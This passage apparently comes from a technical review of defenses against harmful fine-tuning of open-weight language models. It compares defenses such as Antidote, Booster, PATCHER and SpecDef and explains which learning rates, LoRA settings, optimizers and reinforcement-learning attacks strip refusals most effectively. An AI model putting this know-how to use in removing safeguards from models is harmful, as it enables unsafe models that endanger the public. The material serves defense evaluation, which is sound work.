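Huang and colleagues' answer is to leave the fine-tuning alone and repair the model when it is over. Their method, Antidote, looks for the weights that matter most when the model processes harmful text and sets them to zero. It gives each weight *wⱼ* an importance score, taken from earlier work on shrinking models:

hⱼ = (1/|D|) · Σ |wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here D is a set of harmful questions with harmful answers, the sum runs over the examples in D, and Xⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies. A weight scores highly if it is large and receives strong inputs on harmful text. Antidote removes the highest-scoring fraction of weights, 20 percent by default and 5 percent for GSM8K. The calculation does not use the learning rate or the number of epochs, so Huang and colleagues expected the repair to work however the damage was caused.

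Their results partly support this. Antidote's score stayed between 63.6 and 66.8 from five epochs to 40, and it was the only method whose score did not end up close to the undefended model's at the highest learning rate. However, a steady score has limited value when it is high, and the moderation model flagged about two thirds of the repaired model's answers. It also flagged about half of the answers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, which is too low for fine-tuning to have changed much, so the original safety training was probably weak and left any defense little to preserve. The repair also lowered accuracy, which was 13.9 percent after 40 epochs, compared with 24.6 percent for the undefended model.

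Antidote may also not be finding specifically harmful weights. When Huang and colleagues calculated the importance scores on harmless data instead, the average harmfulness score rose only from 67.35 to 68.48. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing important weights of any kind. Antidote might still be useful to a provider, but this result weakens the argument that it undoes the harm at its source.

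Later work gives stronger evidence that defenses fail under longer fine-tuning than that the proposed fixes work. *Panacea* (2025) reports that Vaccine and RepNoise failed as the number of fine-tuning steps grew, even with only 10 percent harmful data. It proposes another repair after fine-tuning, which adds a carefully chosen perturbation to the weights. *Antibody*, which relies on the provider to reduce the influence of harmful examples during training, kept its harmful score below 10 percent from 10 to 100 epochs, whereas the score for Booster, an earlier defense, rose significantly. Antibody's score began to climb at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, though a provider could cap the rate below that value. These results come from Antibody's own paper.

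*Gradient Immunity* (2026) points out that repairs of this kind don't help once the weights are public, because the attacker can skip them. Protection built in before release has to survive as much training as the attacker chooses to run.

### Three epochs against six defenses

Zloczower and colleagues tested how much training such protection survives. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each of their 84 runs.

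One of their six defenses was Vaccine. The others work in different ways:

- VAA perturbs the weights during safety training, where Vaccine perturbs the activations, and gives extra attention to the safety examples on which the model does worst.
- SAM-unlearning trains the model away from harmful answers and looks for weights around which small changes have little effect.
- Booster simulates one harmful training step and penalizes the progress it makes.
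- CTRAP also simulates one such step, but trains the resulting model to produce a fixed error token on ordinary text, so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model.
- SDD teaches the model to answer harmful questions with fluent, irrelevant text, with the aim that undoing this will damage its ability to follow instructions.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all of these defenses prepare the model for a limited attacker. Vaccine, for example, accounts for perturbations up to a certain size, and Booster accounts for one training step ahead. Training can move the weights outside the region these defenses cover, and nothing in the released model stops an attacker from continuing to train.

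Each attack ran for 3,375 steps with eight examples per step, making three passes through the 9,000 records in the same order each time. The experiment therefore tests longer training on a fixed dataset, and an attacker who kept adding new data might do better.

In all 72 attacks on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end of the attack than at release. The mean rise was 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The smallest rise was only 0.022 and each attack was run with one seed, so these results don't show that every attack defeated the defense.

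The clearest failures were on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, all six defended versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended version's 0.528. On Llama-2-7B-Chat at the same learning rate, the version with Vaccine went from 0.013 to 0.393. Its accuracy on general questions also rose from 0.451 to 0.537, because the attack undid some of the defense's side effects along with the defense.

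Other attacks had worse results for the attacker. With CTRAP on Zephyr-7B-β, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while accuracy fell from 0.574 to 0.501, far short of the intended collapse. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell further, from 0.455 to 0.255. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, so an attacker who kept only the final model would have done worse than one who stopped earlier.

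VAA on Zephyr was the only defense that held throughout. Harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. But the defense had already lowered the model's accuracy to 0.425 before the attack began, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues also note that the attack lasted only three epochs and that a longer one might still succeed.

In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch (by step 1,125), over the same range of training as in the undefended model. This makes the paper's emphasis on continued training slightly misleading. A defense that failed only after its designers' training budget ran out should have a curve that rises well after the undefended one, but most of these defenses seem to have delayed the rise very little. This may be partly because of how Zloczower and colleagues built them. They adapted SAM-unlearning,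 for example, from a method for removing biological knowledge, and its original developers might have tuned it differently.

### Early checkpoints and short attacks

At step 104, the run is still in its long warm-up, with the learning rate well below its peak, so the score at that point on the curve is not a reliable measure of what an attacker could achieve with 104 steps.

AdamW moves each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over a run roughly indicates how far the weights can move. By step 104 of the long schedule, that sum equals about 16 steps at the peak rate. If an attacker planned for 104 steps from the start, with a ten-step warm-up and a cosine decay over the rest, the sum would equal about 52 steps at the peak rate. The weights could then move roughly three times as far on the same number of examples.

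The early part of each curve therefore makes the defense look more durable than it would be against an attacker who planned a short run. To find the least training that breaks a defense, an evaluator would have to run a separate attack for each training length, with its own schedule and preferably its own learning rate.

A score that levels off at the end of the curve may do so because the learning rate is falling. Cosine decay cuts the rate to about 28 percent of its peak by step 2,292, the second-to-last checkpoint, and then to almost zero. If an attacker restarted training with a fresh schedule, the score might rise again.

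Zloczower and colleagues take a simple safeguard from older work on attacks against image classifiers, which is to double the number of attack steps and check that success does not increase. According to that older work, few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The same check would have shown that many tests in defense papers were too short, provided that each doubled run had its own learning rate schedule.

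### Claimed and measured endurance

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often claim their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the most durable defenses have lasted only several hundred steps under outside testing. Those that lasted longer usually seriously damaged the model's knowledge and fluency.

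The comparison sets examples against steps, so the gap may be smaller than it sounds. Ten thousand examples, each used once, take 1,250 steps in batches of eight but only 157 in batches of 64. A developer using batches of 64 could therefore truthfully report that a defense withstood 10,000 examples after testing it for fewer than several hundred steps. Dividing one figure by the other doesn't show how much developers exaggerate. Better evidence comes from attacking the same defended weights again, as Qi and colleagues did with RepNoise.

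The tests themselves have differed greatly in length. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, collected the largest numbers of examples and steps in earlier attacks meant to recover hazardous biological knowledge. Several stopped at 20 steps or fewer, which says little about an attacker with an afternoon to spare. The longest in their list, by Łucki and colleagues, took 3,000 steps with one example per step. Qi and colleagues ran only 1,000 steps but used batches of up to 64, so their attack could have processed about 21 times as many examples. A ranking by steps puts the smaller attack first. (The list also gives 500 steps for TAR, whose developers claimed resistance to 5,000.)

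### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues' own defense was to remove text about dangerous biology before training the model, because they reasoned that an attacker would find it harder to teach a model something new than to revive what it already knows. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of 6,178 technical terms. In the stricter version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data. In the milder version, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some of them. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights this way, each on 550 billion tokens.

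O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with two passes over a collection of biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The batch size was 16, the maximum sequence length 2,048 tokens and the learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. They report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with defenses added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defense that scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, but did not change the filtered models' scores.

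This is the longest resistance among the studies described here, but several things limit the result. The test was a set of multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25 percent. Before any attack, the unfiltered model scored 43.2 percent on the version designed to exclude shortcuts, and the filtered models scored about 34 percent, so the whole effect of filtering is measured within a gap of about nine points. The attacks also used a single learning rate. In a side experiment on models with deliberately false biology added to their training data, O'Brien and colleagues found that a warm-up made fine-tuning more stable and slightly more successful. They do not report searching over such settings for the main attack.

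The result also does not carry over to refusals. O'Brien and colleagues ran a smaller test on two 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained, one on ordinary data and one on data without toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. They suggest that filtering works when harm requires precise knowledge but does little when the model only has to comply. Most harmful fine-tuning attacks in the defense literature train models to comply. Even for biology, filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and no defense O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.

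*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for models that predict protein sequences, ranging from 35 million to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at modeling those proteins, but fine-tuning on the removed data restored the ability almost completely. The compute needed grew with model size. These results fit the idea that filtering increases the compute an attacker needs, but they give no reason to expect a filtered model to resist indefinitely.

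### Converting steps into examples and tokens

To compare these attacks, an evaluator has to convert steps into examples, using the batch size, and then into tokens:

tokens processed ≤ steps × batch size × maximum sequence length

This is an upper limit because many examples are shorter than the maximum. *Bergson* (2026), a paper about tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, provides a third case. It describes fine-tuning the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, mostly biology. This was not a test of resistance, but the settings show how little readers can learn from a step count.

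| Fine-tuning run | Steps | Batch size | Maximum length | Examples processed | Tokens processed | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 512 | 27,000 | at most 14 million | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 2,048 | 160,000 | 305 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *Bergson* | about 990 | 128 | 1,024 | about 127,000 | 130 million | 10⁻⁵ |

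The run in *Bergson* has the fewest steps of the three, less than a third as many as the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, but it uses at least nine times as many tokens. Its 130 million tokens would have taken almost 4,000 steps with O'Brien and colleagues' batch size and sequence length.

Token counts are a better guide to how much data and computing an attacker needs, but they leave out the learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues ran the same number of steps on the same tokens at 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻⁴, and under AdamW the weights can move about ten times as far at the higher rate. Token counts can also include tokens that don't contribute to the loss. In their attack, only the tokens of the harmful answer did, so a long question added computation but no direct training signal.

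An attacker cares more about time and money than about the number of steps. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia processors. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they are unsure whether finding suitable training data is a real obstacle. By either figure, a defense that withstands 10,000 steps may stop a casual user but still be inexpensive for a determined one to overcome.

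Another approach is to measure how much longer an attack takes with the defense than without it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this for medical knowledge. They filtered the pretraining data and trained the model at intervals to do worse on the unwanted text. They counted the fine-tuning tokens that each model needed to predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. At one billion weights, their model needed over 20 times as many tokens as one trained with data filtering alone. This ratio is easier to interpret than a bare step count, because the attacker has the same goal for both models and the count stops when the attacker reaches it. The ratio can still change with the learning rate, so an evaluator should look for the best attack on each model separately before calculating it.

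## Low-rank adapters compared with full-parameter tuning

The effect of a learning rate depends on which weights the attacker trains. An attacker with enough hardware can tune every weight in the model, while one with little GPU memory will probably use low-rank adapters (LoRA). A defense that stops one of these attacks may not stop the other, and an evaluator who uses the same settings for both may be comparing a strong attack with a weak one.

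### What LoRA trains

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, which is the only part it trains:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the *rank*. A low rank keeps the correction simple because BA is the sum of only r terms, each a column of B multiplied by the corresponding row of A. The evaluator sets the scaling factor α before training, and it stays constant. B starts at zero and A at small random values, so the adapter has no effect until the first training step.

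For this matrix, the two methods train very different amounts of numbers:

- full-parameter tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- LoRA at rank 8: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39 percent as many

LoRA's savings are mostly in memory, because an optimizer such as AdamW stores two running averages for every weight it trains. Computing time falls by less. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning tools, puts LoRA's computation at slightly more than two thirds of that of full-parameter tuning. LoRA still has to pass every example forward and backward through W, and only avoids calculating a gradient for W.

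The evaluator also chooses the *target layers*, the matrices that receive an adapter. Each block of a language model has attention matrices, which combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP matrices, which process each position separately. The paper that introduced LoRA recommended adapting only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters learn markedly less than MLP-only adapters, even when the attention adapters have a higher rank to match the number of trained weights. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not help further. An attack that adapts only the attention matrices may therefore fail because of its target layers, even if the defense has no effect.

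Reporting an adapter's rank r without its scaling parameter α leaves the attack's strength unclear. The adapter's update is a sum of r terms multiplied by α/r. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for every rank, which makes the update proportional to the average of those terms, so the expected first change to the model does not depend on the rank. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues set α to twice the rank, which fixes α/r at 2. By the same reasoning, the first change then grows with the rank, and at the same learning rate a rank-64 adapter starts out changing the model about eight times as much as a rank-8 adapter.

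### Why equal learning rates are not equal attacks

The first training step shows why the two methods respond differently to the same learning rate η. Under Adam, full-parameter tuning moves each weight by about η. With LoRA, each entry of B moves by about η, but the correction multiplies it by the small entries of A. In the standard setup, those entries are no larger than one divided by the square root of the number of columns, here 1/64. The change to any one weight in W′ is therefore at most

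(α/r) · r · η · (1/64) = α · η / 64

When α is 16, this is a quarter of η. The limit applies only to the first step. As B grows, changes to A also start to affect the model, and the adapter changes the model faster at the same learning rate.

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on general instruction and reasoning data, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate separately for each rank and for full-parameter tuning. High-rank LoRA reached about the same final loss as full-parameter tuning, but its best learning rate was about ten times as high. A formula fitted to searches on 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8. The ratio was also around ten in mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a smaller replication on Qwen3-4B.

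No satisfactory theory explains this ratio. Thinking Machines tried to derive it and got the model's hidden size (the length of its internal activations) divided by 2α. This formula gives 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and an α of 32, and its result would change from model to model, but the measured ratio stayed near ten.

The best learning rate also depends on the length of the run. LoRA begins slowly because B starts at zero. For short runs, Thinking Machines suggest a LoRA rate about 15 times the full-parameter rate, based on anecdotal evidence from runs of under about 100 steps. Many harmful fine-tuning attacks are that short, so an evaluator who uses a full-parameter rate for a short LoRA attack may weaken it considerably. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, people often make this mistake in ordinary fine-tuning, keeping their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA.

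Rank matters less in these experiments, as the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. But that result depends on dividing by the rank, r. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) notes that the best rate shifts with adapter size and proposes a mathematical rule for predicting the shift.

A low adapter rank is unlikely to stop a harmful fine-tuning attack. Thinking Machines estimate that memorizing a dataset takes at most about one bit per token, and cite earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per weight. The attacks in TamperBench use 1,350 examples of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most 2.8 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, which by these estimates could store the whole dataset twice. This calculation is rough and doesn't account for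 how quickly the adapter learns.

### Both methods on the same undefended model

*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares low-rank adapters with full-parameter tuning in attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the defense the paper proposes. It covers supervised attacks, which train the model on harmful questions with harmful answers, and reinforcement-learning attacks, which need only the questions. In the latter, the model writes several answers to each question, a classifier scores how harmful they are, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

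The harmful-answer columns give the percentage of answers that a moderation model flags on two sets of questions. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems and on WMDP-evil. WMDP-evil consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous science and computer security, which Feng and colleagues reworded to give the asker a malicious purpose.

| Attack | Learning rate | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT questions | Harmful answers, HarmBench questions | GSM8K | WMDP-evil |
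|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.75 | 7.75 | 89.4 | 14.96 |
| Supervised, full-parameter | 10⁻⁶ | 30.03 | 22.75 | 87.6 | 30.35 |
| Supervised, full-parameter | 10⁻⁵ | 65.50 | 38.25 | 33.2 | 52.08 |
| Supervised, full-parameter | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 68.05 | 44.00 | 49.4 | 11.80 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 10⁻⁵ | 63.58 | 36.50 | 49.6 | 50.87 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 66.45 | 41.00 | 35.0 | 49.32 |
| Reinforcement learning, full-parameter | 10⁻⁶ | 78.59 | 45.00 | 89.2 | 65.34 |
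| Reinforcement learning, LoRA | 10⁻⁵ | 77.64 | 45.00 | 87.8 | 55.02 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that LoRA "learns less and forgets less" than full-parameter tuning at the same learning rate, but the evidence is thin. At 10⁻⁵, the harmfulness scores differ by about two points, which chance alone could produce with 313 StrongREJECT questions and 400 HarmBench questions. LoRA did preserve more mathematical ability, scoring 49.6 percent on GSM8K compared with 33.2 for full-parameter tuning. But full-parameter tuning also scored 49.4 at a rate five times as high, so GSM8K accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the attack gets stronger. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the two methods scored 49.7 and 49.6 percent.

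The results also show that an evaluator can't match a LoRA attack to a full-parameter one by multiplying the learning rate by ten. On the StrongREJECT questions, LoRA at 10⁻⁵ was more than twice as harmful as full-parameter tuning at 10⁻⁶, its equivalent under that rule, and close to full-parameter tuning at 10⁻⁵. The length of the attack may explain this. The full-parameter runs used 15,000 examples twice in batches of 16, or about 1,875 steps, and if the LoRA runs were as long, they had enough steps to catch up. The factor of ten relates the learning rates at which the two methods learn best, but a model can lose its refusals at much lower rates.

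In the reinforcement-learning attacks, Feng and colleagues did use a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA as for full-parameter tuning, and the two methods produced almost equally harmful models. Thinking Machines similarly found that LoRA matched full-parameter tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, even at rank 1. They argue that the model learns only about one bit from each answer it writes, because the only new information is a single reward. Feng and colleagues' attack generates 128 answers per step, so 100 steps would supply about 12,800 bits, which even the smallest adapter could easily store.

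LoRA did ten points worse than full-parameter tuning on WMDP-evil, and Feng and colleagues consider full-parameter tuning more effective for reinforcement-learning attacks. But the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning made a larger difference than the choice between LoRA and full-parameter tuning. With LoRA, the reinforcement-learning attack kept GSM8K accuracy at 87.8 percent, compared with 35.0 and 49.6 percent for the supervised attacks, and it produced more harmful answers. An evaluator who runs only supervised attacks could therefore miss the more dangerous attack, even after testing both LoRA and full-parameter tuning.

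### Tuned attacks on many models

Hossain and colleagues compared LoRA and full-parameter tuning on 21 models, five of which had added defenses. They searched for the most harmful settings for each model and method, counting only attacks that lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by at most a tenth. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.82 for full-parameter tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. Both searches covered learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, so LoRA could use a higher rate where that helped.

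This is better evidence than a comparison at one shared learning rate, and it suggests that LoRA is not inherently a much weaker attack. It does not show that the methods are equally effective against each model, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The limit on lost accuracy also matters, because when Hossain and colleagues removed it, the most harmful full-parameter attack on Qwen3-8B reduced the model's accuracy from 59 to 18 percent.

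Hossain and colleagues' own checks of two defenses show that the result of a single LoRA attack can be misleading. They ran the attacks to confirm that their copies of the defenses worked. CTRL, which rewrites training data to make harmful answers less likely to take hold, lowered the StrongREJECT score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.58 to 0.37. Booster lowered it on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03, but the undefended model's score of only 0.18 suggests that the attack was too weak to test the defense well. In the later search on three other models, tuned LoRA attacks raised the score to at least 0.82 for every version of Booster.

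### LoRA against altered weights

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to attack OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. They report that adapting a single layer undid its refusals in as few as 70 steps, which seems to be a favorable case for the attacker. In their results table, the undefended model took an average of 580 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and 193 at 10⁻³, before a classifier flagged more than 60 percent of its answers. The adapters had rank 8 and an α of 16. For the comparison with the defended model, the team adapted MLP matrices in one early, one middle and one late layer.

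They then applied SpecDef, which multiplies the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs most) of selected weight matrices and compensates elsewhere to keep the model's output the same. The paper uses α for this multiplier, which is a different quantity from LoRA's α. The table gives the mean number of steps, over three seeds, before a run either passed the 60 percent mark or broke down.

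| Model | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 580 | 236 | 193 |
| SpecDef, multiplier 1,000 | 16, some runs broke down | 10, some runs broke down | 10, all runs broke down |
| SpecDef, multiplier 10,000 | 10, all runs broke down | 10, all runs broke down | 10, all runs broke down |

A run "broke down" when the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. With a multiplier of 1,000, the defense made the attack easier at the lowest learning rate, where at least one run reached the attacker's goal without breaking down and in far fewer steps than the undefended model needed. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attack ruined the model. Rosati and colleagues also found that altering a single layer was not enough to resist LoRA. The results in the table are for five altered layers.

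In full-parameter attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a multiplier of 10,000 left at least one of the three runs intact at each learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and only a multiplier of one million ruined all runs at every rate tested. The difference from the LoRA results doesn't show that SpecDef resists LoRA better, because the two experiments used different models and the LoRA rates were between 3 and 1,000 times as high as the full-parameter ones. A higher rate makes training more likely to break down, which counts as a success for this defense.

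### Why a defense might stop only one method

The simplest explanation for a difference between adapter and full-parameter results is that the learning rate was better chosen for one method than the other. An evaluator can rule this out by searching for the best learning rate for each method separately. If a gap remains, the defense's own training may be the cause. Some defenses train the model to withstand simulated attacks. If those attacks all update every weight, the model may not become resistant to adapter attacks.

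The gap could also arise because LoRA leaves the defended weights in place and adds a limited correction. This could help the defender if the protection lies in those weights, because full-parameter tuning can overwrite them while LoRA has to work around them. It could equally help the attacker if the defense is meant to ruin the model when the weights move too far, since a small correction may restore compliance with harmful requests without triggering the collapse.

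There is good evidence that LoRA and full-parameter tuning change weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, while full-parameter tuning does not. Scaling these directions down after training restored much of what the models had forgotten, with little loss on the new task. The paper studied fine-tuning in general, so it does not establish that this difference determines whether an attack on a defense succeeds.

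SpecDef gives some evidence about the cause. It involves no simulated attacks, so its resistance to LoRA can't come from training against LoRA. Rosati and colleagues show that the loss's curvature with respect to one layer's weights can depend on the weights of other layers. An adapter therefore has to train through the altered matrices even though it never changes them. Leaving the defended weights in place seems to preserve the defense in this case.

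A defense tuned against weak LoRA attacks can fail against stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues chose new settings for the Booster defense by testing it against a LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the new settings lowered the score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength LoRA attack still defeated the defense. They changed only Booster's settings, so training on strong simulated LoRA attacks might still work better.

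A more direct experiment would train two copies of the same defense, one against full-parameter attacks only and one against both full-parameter and LoRA attacks, and then attack each copy with both methods, tuning each attack separately. If only the second copy resisted LoRA, the first copy's weakness would likely be due to the lack of simulated LoRA attacks in its training. To test the other explanation, an evaluator could keep the defense fixed and raise the adapter's rank, retuning the learning rate each time. If the gap closed as the rank rose, that would suggest that the limited size of LoRA's correction was responsible.

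### What a test of one method supports

If a LoRA attack fails, an attacker with more memory may still succeed by tuning every weight. LoRA may also succeed where full-parameter tuning fails. Full-parameter tuning can represent any weights that LoRA can produce, because adding (α/r)BA to W gives an ordinary matrix, but the two methods follow different paths through the possible weights during training. Full-parameter tuning may ruin the model or leave it still refusing harmful requests, while LoRA produces a harmful version.

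An evaluator with a small budget can reasonably start with LoRA, which is cheaper than full-parameter tuning and which Hossain and colleagues found almost as effective on average. The usual check that the attack works on the undefended model needs a learning rate chosen for LoRA. If the defended model then resists the attack, the evaluator can report resistance to LoRA at the ranks, target layers and learning rates tested, but needs to run full-parameter attacks before making a broader claim.

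## PATCHER and the effect of optimizer and batch size

Most of the tests described so far kept the optimizer and the batch size fixed. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, varies both. It presents PATCHER, a defense against full-parameter attacks on open-weight models. The team attacked PATCHER with three optimizers, three batch sizes, and several learning rates and schedules, and found that some of these changes weaken it considerably.

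### How optimizers turn one gradient into different updates

Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, and the learning rate is 10⁻⁵. SGD moves the first weight by 10⁻⁶ and the second by 10⁻⁸. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, so it moves both weights by about 10⁻⁵ at the first step. AdaFactor also divides by typical size, but it estimates that size from one average per row and one per column of the weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it stores 8,192 averages, while AdamW stores almost 17 million. A weight whose gradient is much smaller than the others in its row and column therefore moves less under AdaFactor than under AdamW.

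The PATCHER tests use two optimizers besides AdamW. Like AdamW, RMSProp divides by the typical gradient size, but it divides the current gradient rather than a running average of gradients. Muon works on a whole matrix at once and reshapes the update to be about equally strong in every direction.

Raising the batch size from 4 to 16 halves the noise in the gradient, but it also reduces one pass through 1,000 examples from 250 steps to 63. AdamW's steps stay about the same size, so an attacker who does this without changing the learning rate or the number of epochs can't move the weights as far.

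### Training against longer simulated attacks

Some earlier defenses also train the model against simulated attacks, but these are short. Booster looks one training step ahead, and TAR, in the version the PATCHER team tested, looks 64 steps ahead. Longer simulations are expensive because these methods run a new one for every update of the defended model. PATCHER runs a longer attack and uses its result many times:

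1. Copy the current model and train the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps with AdamW.
2. Subtract the current model's weights from the copy's weights. The difference, δ, is the *attack vector*.
3. Train the current model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers to harmful requests, both with its own weights and with δ added to them.
4. Start again from the first step, for 15 rounds in all.

The loss in the third step is

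L = α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the ordinary training loss on safe answers and α, here 0.5, sets the balance between the attacked and the unattacked weights. Higher values of α gave more protection, but at α = 1 training became unstable and the model could produce incoherent text.

The procedure takes 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 updates of the defended model. Running a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million attack steps. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training, 2.5 for TAR and 3.32 for Booster.

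The team also gives a theoretical reason for simulating longer attacks. Ideally, each update would follow the gradient of the safe loss after the real attack, which lasts T_test steps. PATCHER uses the gradient after a simulated attack of T_train steps. For a small learning rate η, the relative error σ of this substitute satisfies

σ ≤ η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)] + O(η²)

M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the harmful and the safe loss, and G bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. Reusing an old attack vector for k updates adds only a term proportional to η² · T · k, where T is the length of both attacks, so the team expected reuse to do little damage.

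In the experiments, simulating attacks of only 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and then more slowly. The formula predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. The real attack had 2,000 steps, so raising the simulated steps from 50 to 300 lowers the second term by only 13 percent and leaves the first unchanged. The team suggests that the gains level off because the simulated attack uses different data from the real one.

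The proof also assumes that both attacks use plain gradient descent with the same data and learning rate, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses a different optimizer or a higher learning rate than the defender simulated.

### Changing one setting at a time

For the main tests, the team used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model that it first trained to follow instructions. It then applied one of four defenses (PATCHER, Vaccine, Booster or TAR) or, as a baseline, trained the model on the same safe answers with no special defense.

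The default attack was full-parameter tuning for 2,000 steps with AdamW, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 4. The training data were 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 800 GSM8K mathematics problems, so the attack made eight passes through them. Another model, Qwen3-Max, then rated answers to three sets of harmful questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers with the top rating.

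The table gives the average over the three sets of questions. The default results are means over five seeds, but the team does not report variation between seeds for the other rows.

| Change to the default attack | Baseline | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 88.1 | 20.9 |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.3 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.9 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 90.4 | 64.4 |
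| Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 70.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 80.4 | 59.1 |
| RMSProp | 55.7 | 63.5 | 55.1 | 88.3 | 44.9 |
| Muon | 7.1 | 27.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 4.0 |
| Batch size 8 | 37.4 | 63.1 | 45.6 | 84.5 | 31.3 |
| Batch size 16 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 19.7 |
| Cosine schedule | 39.8 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 86.3 | 28.0 |
| Warm-up, then constant | 38.9 | 61.4 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 23.9 |

Each row is a different attack, so scores should be compared only within a row. PATCHER has the lowest score in every row except Muon, where it scored 4.0 percent and Booster scored 1.9 percent. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, PATCHER scored 64.4 percent and Booster scored 82.4 percent.

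The Muon attack hardly worked on the baseline either, so it is a poor test of any defense. A low learning rate is a likely reason. The team doesn't give a separate rate for Muon. In its original form, Muon changes the weights of a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix, a size found in this model, by only about 1/39 of the learning rate per step on average. If the team kept the rate at 10⁻⁵, the Muon attack was much weaker than the AdamW one, and a higher rate might have made it succeed.

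Changing from AdamW to RMSProp raised the baseline's score only from 51.1 to 55.7, but raised PATCHER's from 20.9 to 44.9. Doubling the learning rate had almost the same effect, adding 6 points for the baseline and 24 for PATCHER. Both changes removed most of PATCHER's advantage without making the attack much stronger in general.

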